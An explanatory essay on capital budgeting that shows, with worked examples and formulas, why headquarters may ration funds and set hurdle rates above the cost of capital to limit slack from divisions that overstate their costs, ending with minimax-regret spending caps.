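# Capital rationing and high hurdle rates as a check on overstated requests, and what they would cost when applied to compute

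## Why a headquarters would refuse projects that pay

Capital budgeting is how a firm decides which long-term investments to fund, such as a new plant, a drug trial or a computer system that will take three years to build. In a large firm, divisions such as product lines or regional businesses request money from headquarters, which sets the rules for granting it and bears the cost. The divisions usually know more about their projects and needs than headquarters does. Economists have studied this arrangement since the early 1980s, and one of their results is that headquarters can do better by rejecting some profitable projects than by funding every request.

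### The textbook rule and what firms do instead

The standard advice to firms is to follow the net-present-value rule, which values money that arrives next year at less than the same amount today, because today's money could earn a return in the meantime. That return, called the cost of capital, is what the owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017), David Matsa, a finance professor at Northwestern University, uses a factory as an example. Instead of building it, the firm could pay the money out as a dividend and the shareholders could invest it in another company, so the factory has to return at least as much as that company would.

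Write r for the cost of capital. A project that takes an outlay k today and brings in q a year from now has a net present value of

q / (1 + r) − k

and under the rule the firm accepts every project for which this number is positive. Take an outlay of 100 that brings in 112, with a cost of capital of 8 per cent. The 112 is worth 112 / 1.08 today, or about 103.7, so the net present value is about 3.7 and the firm should go ahead.

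Many firms would reject the project above. They set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return headquarters requires to approve a project, often well above the cost of capital. The project returns only 12 per cent, so it would fail a hurdle of 15. Matsa and his co-authors found these same rates on average among 127 American firms, 8 per cent for the cost of capital and 15 for the hurdle. According to textbook theory, a firm that rejects every project with a return between the two rates is giving up profit.

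### A project with two possible costs

One explanation depends on headquarters not knowing what a project will cost. Suppose a project is worth 110 to headquarters, in today's money, and is equally likely to cost 80 or 100. Only the division knows which, and headquarters cannot check the cost, even afterwards. The division has no money of its own, so it cannot make up a shortfall. If it receives more than the project costs, its manager spends the excess on things she likes.

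Headquarters could simply ask. But if it promises to pay whatever cost the division reports, a division with a cost of 80 will report 100, and the report is useless. That leaves two policies worth considering. Headquarters can grant 100 every time, and gain 10 whatever the true cost was. Or it can announce that it will pay 80 and no more. A division with a cost of 80 then goes ahead and headquarters gains 30; a division with a cost of 100 cannot go ahead and headquarters gains nothing. (A grant of 90 would be pointless: it is still too little for the dear project and 10 too much for the cheap one.)

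| Headquarters' gain | Cost is 80 | Cost is 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every request at 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fund only at 80 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Full information | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The bottom row shows the full-information benchmark, the result headquarters would reach if it knew everything the division knows. Neither policy matches it, but refusing the more expensive project raises the average from 10 to 15, even though that project would have brought in 10. Headquarters cannot offer 100 for the expensive project alone, so to collect 10 when the cost is 100, it has to overpay by 20 when the cost is 80.

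The overpayment is called slack, meaning resources granted beyond the minimum the task needs. The 10 that headquarters gives up by refusing is forgone surplus, the net value of worthwhile projects that a limit excludes. With even odds, slack costs headquarters 10 on average when it funds everything, and forgone surplus costs it 5 on average when it funds no request above 80. Subtracting each from 20 gives the first two rows of the table. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, built the standard model of this trade-off, in which the best hurdle rate is strictly above the cost of capital.

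Even odds are not essential. Let p be the probability that the project is cheap. Funding every request brings in 10 whatever p is, while funding only at 80 brings in 30p, so the refusal pays whenever p is above one third. If only one project in four is cheap, the limit yields 7.5 and headquarters should fund everything. For a project worth V with a low cost L and a high cost H, the condition is

p > (V − H) / (V − L)

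and the value of the project matters a good deal. If the project were worth 102, the limit would pay as soon as p passed one in eleven. If it were worth 180, p would have to exceed 0.8. A strict limit suits projects that only just pay in the dear case, and it is a poor idea for very valuable ones.

The hurdle rate has to limit what a division can request for the cheap project as well as exclude the expensive one. Suppose the project pays off after a year and the cost of capital is 8 per cent, so that a present value of 110 corresponds to a payoff of 118.8 next year. On an outlay of 100 that is a return of 18.8 per cent, so a hurdle of 20 per cent would exclude the expensive project. But a division with the cheap project could then ask for 99, clear the hurdle, and keep 19. Headquarters would gain 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.5, which is worse than either policy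 in the table. To hold the grant to 80, headquarters needs a hurdle of 48.5 per cent.

The comparison so far counts only gains to headquarters. If the manager's enjoyment of slack counted too, funding every request would produce 20 on average (10 for each side) against 15 under the limit, and the limit would be wasteful. Headquarters can also get something back from slack. In *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues model a manager who searches harder for a good project because she expects to enjoy more slack if she finds one. They also cite an older argument that slack funds experiments a tight budget would rule out, usually illustrated by 3M's chance discovery of Post-it Notes. If half of the slack in the two-cost example came back to headquarters in ways like these, the limit would no longer have an advantage.

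### Screening

A take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 reveals the division's cost, which asking could not do, because the division will accept if its cost is 80 and decline if its cost is 100. A rule that makes the division's choices reveal what it knows is called screening. Insurance is the usual example, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) used it when it awarded the economics prize to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. An insurer cannot see which customers are likely to have accidents, but it can offer a much lower premium to anyone who agrees to a higher deductible (the part of each claim that the customer pays). Customers then sort themselves into risk classes by what they pick. The Academy's scientific background paper describes the general method as "screening through self-selection" from a menu of contracts.

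Once the division has declined 80, headquarters knows that the cost is 100 and that it could still gain 10 by paying it. If headquarters gives in, divisions will learn to expect this, and those with a cost of 80 will also decline and wait for the better offer, which makes the limit useless. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* finds the same difficulty when a high hurdle rate or a fixed budget replaces the net-present-value rule as a check on managers who shirk. Both restrictive rules need some mechanism to stop the firm from expanding the investment later.

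### Why a request may exceed the need

In the two-cost example, the manager overstates the cost because she keeps the difference. Real requests can be larger than needed for at least four reasons, and headquarters sees only the amount requested.

Managers may want a larger division for its own sake. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, pointed out that growth puts more resources under a manager's control and that managers' pay rises with sales. Firms that reward middle managers through promotion also need growth to create new posts. His main case was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies flush with cash kept exploring although the average return was below the cost of capital. The estimates he cites for the present value of future cash flow from each dollar spent on finding and developing oil range from less than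 60 cents to 90 cents. This preference for growth is usually called empire-building, and what the manager gains from each extra unit of resources, apart from the firm's profit, is her private benefit. Suppose one more unit of capital returns 0.9 in present value and gives the manager a private benefit of 0.2. Headquarters loses 0.1 on it, but a manager who cares about the sum of profit and private benefit gains 0.1, so she requests it.

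Empire-building makes a project too large, whereas slack that the manager can enjoy makes the firm overpay for the right project. The extra money doesn't go into the project. It pays for a bigger staff than the work requires, comfortable travel, or an easier schedule. In the model by Arya and colleagues, the manager's satisfaction rises one for one with the gap between what headquarters transfers and what production costs.

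*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) distinguishes deliberate manipulation of forecasts from overconfidence, which leads managers to sincerely overestimate the returns on their projects. Screening cannot detect overconfidence, because headquarters can learn from a manager's choice only what the manager knows. A manager who expects 110 from a project that will return 90 accepts an offer of 80 as readily as one of 100. The low limit still protects headquarters, which gains 10 instead of losing 10, but only as a safety margin. Headquarters could get the same protection by marking down the forecasts of managers with a record of optimism.

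A division may also ask for more than it expects to spend because it wants a reserve against bad luck. If a project will cost 80 nine times in ten and 100 the tenth time, a request for 100 is honest, and a firm limit of 80 will sometimes use up the money before the project is finished. It is hard to say how large the reserve should be. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites John Graham of Duke University, who reports that chief financial officers trust only about the first two years of five- or ten-year forecasts. Graham also suggests that managers may keep conservative slack because they know nobody can foresee how likely or how large rare disasters will be.

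In agency models, someone acts for another but has aims of her own. These models deal with private benefit and slack, and in both cases the manager knows the truth and gains by hiding it. Antle and Eppen and most of their successors model slack. Hu and colleagues model private benefit, and their manager knows her project's expected returns, so the model excludes honest error. It also has no later date at which a division could run into trouble and draw on a reserve. The limits these models recommend are therefore for a headquarters that suspects self-interest. Where requests are high because managers are hopeful or prudent, such a limit may still save money, but the calculation behind it no longer applies.

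### Scarcity and deliberate refusal

Firms also turn down good projects simply because some resource is scarce. AccountingTools' *Capital rationing definition* separates hard capital rationing, where lenders or investors will not supply more money, from soft capital rationing, where management caps the budget although more money is available. Even a cap that management chooses freely may protect a scarce resource. In *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, the study behind the survey figures above, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) found that firms with ample access to capital but few qualified managers appear to pass up profitable projects to be ready for better ones.

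A project that headquarters refuses because a resource is scarce does not really pay once that resource is properly priced. Suppose a project worth 110 costs 100 and also ties up a team that could earn 15 elsewhere. Its net present value is 110 − 100 − 15, or −5, so headquarters should refuse it even if it knew everything. In deliberate rationing, headquarters refuses a project that pays after every cost, to avoid overpaying for others. Capital rationing in this stricter sense means granting less than would be worth granting if headquarters knew everything the division knows. If headquarters did learn all of that, it would stop refusing projects for the sake of screening but would still refuse some because of scarcity. Getting more of the scarce resource would have the opposite effect.

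Lack of money cannot fully explain rationing in practice. In *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms*, Taggart observes that firms seem to ration funds to their divisions even when the firm itself can raise as much as it likes. He compares a fixed ration with a price, under which each division pays a charge for capital and takes as much as it wants. The ration works better when managers overlook how their investments affect the rest of the firm, and the price works better when managers hold valuable information that is hard to pass on. The second finding counts against rationing in the situation that screening is meant for. But a price restrains only managers who bear the charge, and the manager in the two-cost example does not bear it because she has no money of her own.

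A high hurdle does not prove that headquarters is screening requests either. Barry, Carlin and colleagues argue in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that a hurdle above the cost of capital helps a firm bargain with outsiders. Nearly 80 per cent of the finance chiefs surveyed in the paper report such a hurdle. Rice Business' *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?* gives the example of a manager buying land for a plant, who can point to the hurdle and tell the seller that the deal is off unless the price falls. Much as in the two-cost example, but with a landowner in place of the division, the firm loses some deals and pays less for the rest.

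A headquarters that does mean to screen has several tasks, roughly in this order. It must first choose the limit, by a method that depends on whether it can estimate p or has no probabilities it trusts. It must then decide what to use alongside the limit, since an audit or a well-designed bonus may let it set a looser one. Next, it has to hold the limit when a division asks for more, and check evidence from firms and experiments to see whether managers respond as the models assume. Finally, it must count the forgone surplus, in money if the resource is capital, or in hours of computing if groups of AI agents draw on a pool they do not own.

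## Setting a cut-off when the likely costs are known

With only two possible costs, headquarters needed only one probability to decide whether to refuse the expensive project. More often the cost could fall anywhere in a range, and headquarters has to choose a cut-off, the highest cost at which it commits itself to fund a project. If it has funded enough similar projects to know how often each cost occurs, it can calculate the best cut-off.

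### Who knows what, and when

Later writers describe the manager's private information in Antle and Eppen's model in two ways. Baiman, Heinle and Saouma, in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, say that everyone knows the project's cost but only the manager knows its rate of return, so she gains by understating the return. Baiman and Heinle (2010), in *Multi-Stage Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, say that everyone knows the revenue but only the manager knows the cost, so she gains by overstating the cost. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent. If a project will certainly bring in 121 next year, a manager who knows it costs 95 today also knows it returns 27 per cent, and claiming a lower return means asking for more money.

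Headquarters can see whether the project succeeds, and it fails with too little money, but slack is harder to see. Baiman and colleagues point out that an audit would catch money spent on a holiday or an inflated salary, but not an unnecessary purchase of the kind of thing the project needs. Their example is a firm that tests a new regional market before entering it. The manager has to hire local people and set up facilities. The auditor can confirm that she did so, but can't tell how many people the trial needed.

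She also has little reason to hand money back. McGraw Hill's *Capital rationing models* describes a plant manager who must return whatever he hasn't spent by the end of the year. He may buy pink carpeting for the foundry floor instead, because leftover money would weaken his case for a high budget next year.

The manager first learns the project's cost. Headquarters then announces a rule that states, for each cost she might report, whether it will fund the project and how much it will pay. Finally, she reports a cost, and headquarters follows the rule.

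Headquarters has to commit to the rule before it hears the report. It must not later fund a project it has refused, as in the two-cost example, and it must pay the full amount it promised. If headquarters has promised 95 and the manager reports 85, headquarters would like to pay 85, but a manager who expects that will not report 85. Arya and colleagues doubt that a firm could specify, when it hires a manager, how it will ration resources at every future date. The model requires headquarters to keep its word only from the announcement until it pays, though doing so for project after project is harder.

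### Why every funded project gets the same budget

If headquarters pays 85 to a manager who reports 85 and 95 to one who reports 95, a manager whose cost is 85 will report 95 and keep 10. Managers will overstate their costs whenever a higher report brings a larger budget, so headquarters must give every project it funds the same budget. That budget must cover the most expensive project headquarters intends to fund and has no reason to exceed that project's cost. Headquarters also cannot refuse a report of 90 while funding a report of 95, because a manager whose cost is 90 would report 95.

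Headquarters only has to choose a cut-off. It funds every project that costs that much or less, pays the cut-off for each, and rejects the rest. Baiman and colleagues prove this for a one-period problem with the same structure as Antle and Eppen's. The manager's slack is the cut-off minus her true cost, so the cheapest projects produce the most slack.

Since the budget does not depend on the report, headquarters can skip it and post an offer. Auction theory has the same result for a seller. According to *Pricing Public Goods for Private Sale* (2013), naming a price is the best way to sell one item to one buyer when the seller knows only the odds of each valuation. Headquarters is like a buyer naming a price to one supplier.

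Headquarters might still hope for something between funding and refusing. In the two-cost example, it could fund the project that costs 100 with some probability z. A manager with a cost of 80 could then claim 100 and expect slack of 20z, so headquarters would have to pay her 80 + 20z to get the truth. With even odds its average gain would be

½(30 − 20z) + ½(10z) = 15 − 5z

which is highest when z is 0. If fewer than one project in three were cheap, the gain would rise with z and headquarters should set z to 1. The gain is a straight line in z, so the best choice always lies at one end of it (or anywhere, if the line is flat).

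Shrinking the high-cost project works no better than funding it by lottery if every unit costs and earns the same. Running the project at half size halves both its profit and the slack that a false report would yield, and so does funding it half the time. Arya and colleagues use a linear model of this kind, with three possible costs per unit.

### From a linear programme to a formula

Antle and Eppen used a linear programme, which finds the best values of several quantities when the objective and all the constraints are linear in them. The programme starts from a finite list of possible costs, each with a probability. For each cost, headquarters chooses whether to fund and how much to pay. It must ensure that the money covers the cost and that no manager can gain by misreporting hers.

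Suppose a project is worth 110 in today's money, and its cost is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. A cut-off of 80 brings headquarters 30 one time in five, or 6 on average. A cut-off of 90 brings in 20 two times in five, which averages 8, and a cut-off of 100 brings in 10 three times in five, which averages 6. The best cut-off on the list is therefore 90. With 41 equally likely costs, one at each whole number from 80 to 120, the cut-offs 94 and 95 tie for the best. As the steps shrink further, the best cut-off approaches 95, which calculus gives directly.

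The continuous version needs three symbols. Let v be the present value of the project, F(c) the probability that its cost is c or less, and f(c) the density, which measures how thickly costs are packed around c. If headquarters sets a cut-off of c\*, it funds a project with probability F(c\*) and gains v − c\* each time. It therefore maximises

(v − c\*) F(c\*)

Raise the cut-off by a tiny amount d. Headquarters now funds a few more projects, a share f(c\*)d of the total, and gains v − c\* on each. It also pays d more for every project it was already funding, a share F(c\*) of the total. At the best cut-off the gain and the loss are equal:

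(v − c\*) f(c\*) = F(c\*), or v − c\* = F(c\*) / f(c\*)

The left-hand side is the profit on the most expensive project headquarters funds. That profit would be zero if headquarters could see the costs and followed the net-present-value rule. Here, headquarters stops funding projects while the last one still earns a clear profit.

Moving c\* to the other side gives v = c\* + F(c\*)/f(c\*). The right-hand side is the virtual cost. *Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022) takes this quantity from Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of auctions and applies it to a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible. A project's virtual cost is its own cost plus the extra slack that headquarters concedes on all cheaper projects by agreeing to fund this one. Headquarters should fund a project when its virtual cost is no higher than its value.

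The formula can have more than one solution. *When to Limit Market Entry under Mandatory Purchase* (2020) sets out Myerson's conditions for a seller, which are reversed for a buyer. If F(c)/f(c) never falls as c rises, the virtual cost always rises with c and can equal v only once. Uniform and normal distributions both meet this condition.

The formula can give the wrong cut-off when costs come in two clusters. Suppose half of all projects cost between 80 and 85, half cost between 100 and 105, every cost within a cluster is equally likely, and v is 110. The formula holds at 102.5, where headquarters gains about 5.6, but a cut-off of 85, the top of the lower cluster, yields 12.5. The formula misses this cut-off because the density drops to zero there. Auction theorists handle such cases by "ironing", which smooths out the stretches where virtual cost falls. With one division and one project,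 headquarters can calculate (v − c\*)F(c\*) over the whole range and choose the cut-off that gives the highest value.

### Costs between 80 and 120

A division has a project that will bring in 121 in a year, and the cost of capital is 10 per cent, so v is 121 / 1.10, or 110. Every cost between 80 and 120 is equally likely. The probability that the cost is c or less is then (c − 80)/40, the density is 1/40, and F(c)/f(c) is simply c − 80. The formula becomes

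110 − c\* = c\* − 80

and the cut-off is 95. A project that needs 95 and brings in 121 returns 27.4 per cent, so that is the hurdle rate the cut-off implies, against a cost of capital of 10.

If headquarters could see the costs, it would fund every project that needs less than 110, which is 75 per cent of them. Their average surplus is 15, or 11.25 across all projects, including those it turns down. With the cut-off at 95, headquarters funds 37.5 per cent of projects and gains 15 on each, or 5.63 across all projects. The managers of the funded projects have between 0 and 15 left over, which averages 2.81 across all projects. The remaining 2.81 is lost because projects that cost between 95 and 110 do not go ahead, although they would have been profitable.

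| Cut-off | Implied hurdle rate | Projects funded | Headquarters' gain | Slack | Forgone surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 42% | 12.5% | 3.13 | 0.31 | 7.81 |
| 90 | 34% | 25% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| 95 | 27% | 37.5% | 5.63 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 21% | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 105 | 15% | 62.5% | 3.13 | 7.81 | 0.31 |
| 110 | 10% | 75% | 0 | 11.25 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the textbook rule when headquarters has to rely on what managers tell it. With a hurdle equal to the cost of capital, every manager with a worthwhile project claims to need 110. Headquarters funds exactly the right projects but gains nothing from them, because all of the surplus turns into slack.

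Headquarters' gain also changes fairly little near the best cut-off. Setting the cut-off 5 too high or 5 too low reduces the gain by 0.63, or about a ninth, but the two errors affect managers differently. At 90 only a quarter of the projects go ahead, while at 100 half do and the managers keep as much as headquarters.

None of this would show up in headquarters' accounts. Each funded project receives 95 and brings in 121, so each appears to return 27 per cent, although the cheapest project would have returned 51 per cent on the money it needed.

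When costs are evenly spread over a range that starts below v and reaches at least up to it, headquarters keeps half the surplus, a quarter goes to slack and a quarter is forgone. The shares change if high-cost projects are more common than low-cost ones. For example, if the density rises in a straight line from zero at 80 to its peak at 120, the best cut-off is 100, and headquarters keeps 2.50 out of a possible 5.63, or 44 per cent.

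### When headquarters should refuse nothing

A valuable project makes refusal expensive, so the cut-off rises with v. For costs spread evenly between L and H, the formula gives

c\* = (v + L) / 2

as long as the result is no higher than H. In the example, a project worth 140 would have a cut-off of 110. Headquarters would still refuse one project in four, and each of those would have brought in at least 20. By doing so it gains 22.5 on average, compared with 20 if it paid 120 every time. Once v reaches 160, the cut-off reaches 120 and headquarters should fund everything. In general, refusing nothing is best when v is at least H + 1/f(H), the virtual cost of the dearest project.

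The spread of costs matters as much as the project's value. If v stays at 110 and the average cost at 100, but costs run only from 98 to 102, headquarters should pay 102 for every project, gaining 8 on each and accepting average slack of 2. When costs are evenly spread, rationing is not worthwhile if the project's value exceeds the average cost by at least one and a half times the width of the range. In this example, that means headquarters should not ration if the range is no wider than about 6.7.

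Some rationing is almost unavoidable when the range of possible costs extends beyond v or when the highest costs are very rare. In the first case, a project that costs 109.99 yields almost no net gain, but agreeing to fund it raises the budget of every cheaper project. In the second, funding the most expensive projects adds few projects and still raises the budget of all the others, so headquarters should exclude at least a few of them however high v is.

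Even when headquarters refuses nothing, the implied hurdle rate is above the cost of capital. A project worth 160 pays 176 next year, which is a return of 47 per cent on a budget of 120. The hurdle's only effect in this case is to hold the budget down to 120.

### Why a proportional cut does not screen

A headquarters that suspects padding may prefer to cut every request by the same percentage, because this seems fairer than turning some divisions down. But divisions that expect the cut can undo it by asking for more. If they expect to receive 80 per cent of what they request, a division that needs 100 asks for 125 and one that needs 80 asks for 100. Both get what they need, neither drops out, and headquarters does not learn which one is cheap.

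That assumes managers want only to cover their costs. A manager who enjoys slack will ask for more, and under a proportional cut she can get any budget by asking for enough. In the 80-to-120 example, she will ask for 137.5, receive 110 and leave headquarters with nothing, the same result as the bottom row of the table. A deeper cut only raises her request. If headquarters grants 60 per cent of what she asks for, she will ask for 183.

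Divisions that do not expect the cut suffer most. If one needs 100 and honestly asks for that, it gets 80 and its project fails, while a division that padded its request can still fund its own. Keeping the size of the cut secret does not help much. A division that needs 100 and fears a cut of 10 to 30 per cent will ask for 143 to be safe. If the cut is 10 per cent, it gets nearly 29 more than it needs.

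If headquarters pays 80 per cent of each request and rejects any request above 118.75, no division can obtain more than 95, which is the cut-off from the formula, and all the screening comes from the ceiling.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, a dollar of slack is worth a dollar to the manager. In practice, she may value pink carpeting at much less than it costs. As long as she prefers some slack to none, she overstates her cost as before and the best cut-off stays at 95. The only difference is that more money is wasted, because part of what headquarters overpays benefits nobody.

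Headquarters can do better if it may pay her to return what she doesn't need. Suppose she values each dollar of slack at θ dollars, with θ below one. A bonus of θ for each dollar returned is then enough to get the money back, and the condition for the best cut-off becomes

v − c\* = θ F(c\*) / f(c\*)

When θ is one half, the cut-off in the example rises from 95 to 100, headquarters funds half of the projects, and its gain rises from 5.63 to 7.50. The cut-off gets closer to 110 as θ gets smaller. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about empire-building without using probabilities. In their model, paying for restraint allows a higher limit when the manager's private benefit from growth is weak, but achieves nothing when that benefit is strong.

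The same formula applies when some of the slack benefits the firm, with θ as the share that does not. In the two-cost example, a limit lost its advantage once half of the slack came back to headquarters. In the present example, the best cut-off with half of the slack coming back would be 100, still well below 110.

A manager may also lose her slack if the project ends early. Baiman and colleagues point out that she can enjoy a lavish office only while she works in it. If headquarters can threaten to abandon the project halfway, it can make reports of high costs unattractive without paying every division the same amount. In their model, the first-stage budget rises with the reported cost.

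A single budget is still the best policy when there are more possible costs, but it may not be when there are different versions of the project. Suppose again that the project costs 80 or 100, with a 40 per cent chance of the lower cost, and that the division can also build a half-size version for half the cost. The full project is worth 110 and the half-size one 58, which is more than half because the most useful parts come first. Refusing the high-cost project yields 12 on average, and funding every request at 100 yields 10. Headquarters can instead offer 90 for the full-size project or 50 for the half-size one. A manager with low costs gets slack of 10 either way and so is willing to build the full-size project, while a manager with high costs can afford only the smaller one. Headquarters then gains 12.8 on average. So when the first units of a project are worth more than the last, it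 can be better to scale down a high-cost project than to refuse it.

A division may also have several projects and room for only one. Antle, Bogetoft and Stark (1999), in *Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information*, show that headquarters can then set a cost target for each project, choose the one whose reported cost is lowest relative to its target, and pay the full target. Suppose project A is worth 110 and has a target of 95, while project B is worth 108 and has a target of 90. If A costs 85 and B costs 82, A is 10 below its target and B only 8, so headquarters funds A and the manager keeps the extra 10. She has no reason to misreport, since she would have picked A herself. But B has the higher net present value, 26 against 25, so limiting slack in this case means funding a slightly worse project, even though headquarters does not turn the division away.

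Rationing may not be the best policy when output depends on the manager's effort as well as on capital. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* models this case and finds that the best policy still rations capital if the two are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. If they are complements, rationing is only one possible outcome.

The assumption that headquarters knows the distribution of costs is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose headquarters believes that costs run from 80 to 120 and sets the cut-off at 95. If costs actually run from 90 to 130, the best cut-off would have been 100, and headquarters gains 1.88 instead of 2.50. If they run from 70 to 110, the best cut-off would have been 90, and it gains 9.38 instead of 10. The loss is 0.63 in both cases, but that is a quarter of the possible gain when costs are higher than expected and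 only a sixteenth when they are lower. If costs start at 95 or above, no division can take up the offer and headquarters gains nothing.

Headquarters can correct such mistakes only slowly through experience. With a cut-off of 95, about 37.5 per cent of divisions should accept, and if the share is very different, headquarters can conclude that the distribution is wrong. But the acceptance rate does not show how costs are spread below 95, which headquarters must know to judge whether a lower cut-off would do better. Asking the managers is unlikely to help, because those who expect their answers to determine next year's cut-off have a reason to overstate their costs. In a new line of business there may be no record of past costs, and headquarters then needs a way to set the cut-off without probabilities.

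## Setting a spending cap when no probabilities can be trusted

Even in a new line of business, headquarters may know some limits. For example, it may be confident that no project there will return more than twice what is invested in it. In the model by Hu and colleagues, headquarters knows only limits of this kind, and its best policy is a spending cap under which the division spends as it sees fit.

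### What headquarters knows

Headquarters has a budget of K and decides how much of it a division may invest. The division's manager knows how much her project would bring in, and how much she would privately enjoy running it, at every level of investment up to K. Headquarters doesn't know either amount, but it knows that neither falls as investment grows and that each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. It also knows that, in present value, a dollar invested brings in at most 1 + α, a net gain of α, and gives the manager a private benefit worth at most B dollars.

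The manager chooses the investment that maximises the firm's profit plus her private benefit. All the money she invests goes into the project, so there is no slack, and she may leave some of the budget unspent. If each dollar invested loses the firm 30 cents and gives her a private benefit worth only 10 cents, she invests nothing, however much headquarters allows.

Without probabilities, headquarters can't compare policies by their average profit. It could instead choose the policy whose lowest possible profit is highest, a criterion called maximin. But a manager may want to invest in a project that brings in less than it costs, so any permission to invest could end in a loss. Under maximin, headquarters would therefore never invest, however good the opportunities might be.

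Hu and colleagues use regret instead, the gap between what headquarters gets and what it would have got under full information. Regret is zero when headquarters turns down a worthless project and large when it turns down an excellent one. They cite Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's partner at Berkshire Hathaway, who wrote that almost all of the company's huge errors were purchases it failed to make. Headquarters works out the largest regret each policy could produce and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed this criterion, minimax regret, in 1951.

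### Deriving the cap

Suppose headquarters caps the division's investment at k. The project may turn out to be excellent, earning α on every dollar, with a manager who gets no private benefit from it. The manager then invests k, but a fully informed headquarters would have invested all of K, so the regret is α(K − k).

The project may also be one that headquarters should never have funded. Suppose it gives its manager B dollars of private benefit for each dollar spent. If B is 1 or more, she is willing to spend the whole of k even on a project that brings in nothing, because her benefit is at least as large as the firm's loss. If B is below 1, she will tolerate a loss of at most B on each dollar, or Bk in total. (At exactly that loss she doesn't care how much she invests, and Hu and colleagues assume that she then does whatever is worst for headquarters.) If β is the smaller of B and 1, the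 regret is βk in both cases.

The worst regret under a cap of k is therefore at least the larger of α(K − k) and βk. Headquarters can't avoid this with a more complicated rule, such as permitting small and large investments but nothing in between. In both examples the manager invests the highest amount the rule permits, so the regret depends only on that amount.

We still need to check that no other project could cause more regret. Suppose the ideal investment, the one a fully informed headquarters would choose, lies within the cap, so the manager could have chosen it. If she invests less, her private benefit is no higher than at the ideal amount, so profit can't be lower and there is no regret. If she invests more, her extra private benefit must make up for the lost profit, so the loss can't exceed B per extra dollar. The firm also can't lose more than the extra dollars themselves. The regret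 is therefore at most β for each dollar above the ideal, and since she can invest at most k, the total is at most βk.

Now suppose the ideal investment lies above the cap. The manager could have invested k, where her private benefit is at least as large as at any smaller amount. If she invests less than k, profit must be at least as high at the amount she chose. So headquarters does no worse than if she had invested k. Each dollar above the cap would have earned at most α, so the regret is at most α(K − k).

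Raising the cap reduces the possible regret over missed profit and increases the possible regret over wasted spending. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

α(K − k) = βk, or k = αK / (α + β)

### Three budgets of 100,000

The table applies the formula to a budget of 100,000 and compares the cap with setting no limit and with investing nothing.

| Best net return α | Overspending loss β | Cap | Worst regret | Worst regret with no cap | Worst regret with no investment |
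|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 66,667 | 33,333 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 90,909 | 90,909 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, the best project doubles the firm's money, so the 33,333 that the cap holds back could have earned another 33,333. The worst project the manager would agree to run loses half of what she spends, so spending the full 66,667 on it would also lose 33,333. In the second row, she may be willing to waste every dollar, so headquarters lowers the cap.

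The cap should be loose when the possible upside is large. In the third row, every dollar that headquarters holds back might have earned ten, so it holds back only about 9,100. Headquarters would lose little protection against waste by dropping the cap, because its worst regret would rise only from 90,909 to 100,000. If the best project earned only 10 per cent, with β still at 1, the cap would fall to 9,091.

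The cap is a fixed share of the budget K, so doubling K doubles the cap. A higher cost of capital lowers it, because future income is worth less today. Suppose the best project brings in 220 next year for every 100 invested and β is 1. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, α is 1 and the cap is half the budget, while at 20 per cent, α is about 0.83 and the cap is about 45 per cent of the budget. A higher B also lowers the cap, but only until B reaches 1. Beyond that point the manager may already be willing to waste the whole amount, so a stronger taste for growth can't make the worst case worse.

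The formula also depends on how much weight the manager gives the firm's profit. Hu and colleagues assume that she values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar of private benefit. If she gave profit half that weight, she would tolerate twice the loss for the same private benefit, which has the same effect as doubling B. In the first row, β would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the cap would drop from 66,667 to 50,000.

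A planner with no manager to consult can arrive at the same formula. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers someone choosing between two medical treatments who knows only the lowest and highest average result each could have. Under minimax regret, she gives some patients one treatment and the rest the other. If the two options are instead keeping money, which certainly earns zero, and investing it, which earns between −β and α per dollar, Manski's formula invests a share α / (α + β) of the money, the same share as the cap.

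So when B is 1 or more, the manager's knowledge doesn't reduce the worst regret. In the second row, headquarters could invest 50,000 itself, knowing nothing about the project, and its worst regret would still be 50,000. The manager helps only in less extreme cases. For instance, if the project is worthless and she has no taste for growth, she invests nothing and saves the firm 50,000. When B is below 1, her knowledge also reduces the worst regret, which is why it is only 33,333 in the first row.

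### Paying managers to hold back

Headquarters may be able to set a higher cap if it pays managers to invest less. Hu and colleagues let the payment depend only on how much the manager invests, since a project's results may take years to arrive. The best payment is highest when she invests nothing, falls as she invests more, and reaches zero at the cap. Any payment at the cap would be wasted, because headquarters could subtract the same amount from every payment without changing her choice. Headquarters still needs the cap because it can't charge the manager for investing more, so it can't use the payment to discourage further investment once the payment reaches zero.

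In their main example, a dollar can bring in at most 2 (so α is 1), and B is also 1. Without payments, the cap and the worst regret are both 0.50 of the budget. With payments, the cap rises to about 0.65 and the worst regret falls to about 0.35. On a budget of 100,000, their formula gives the following schedule.

| Manager invests | Payment to manager |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,400 |
| 33,333 | 13,000 |
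| 50,000 | 6,500 |
| 64,800 (the cap) | 0 |

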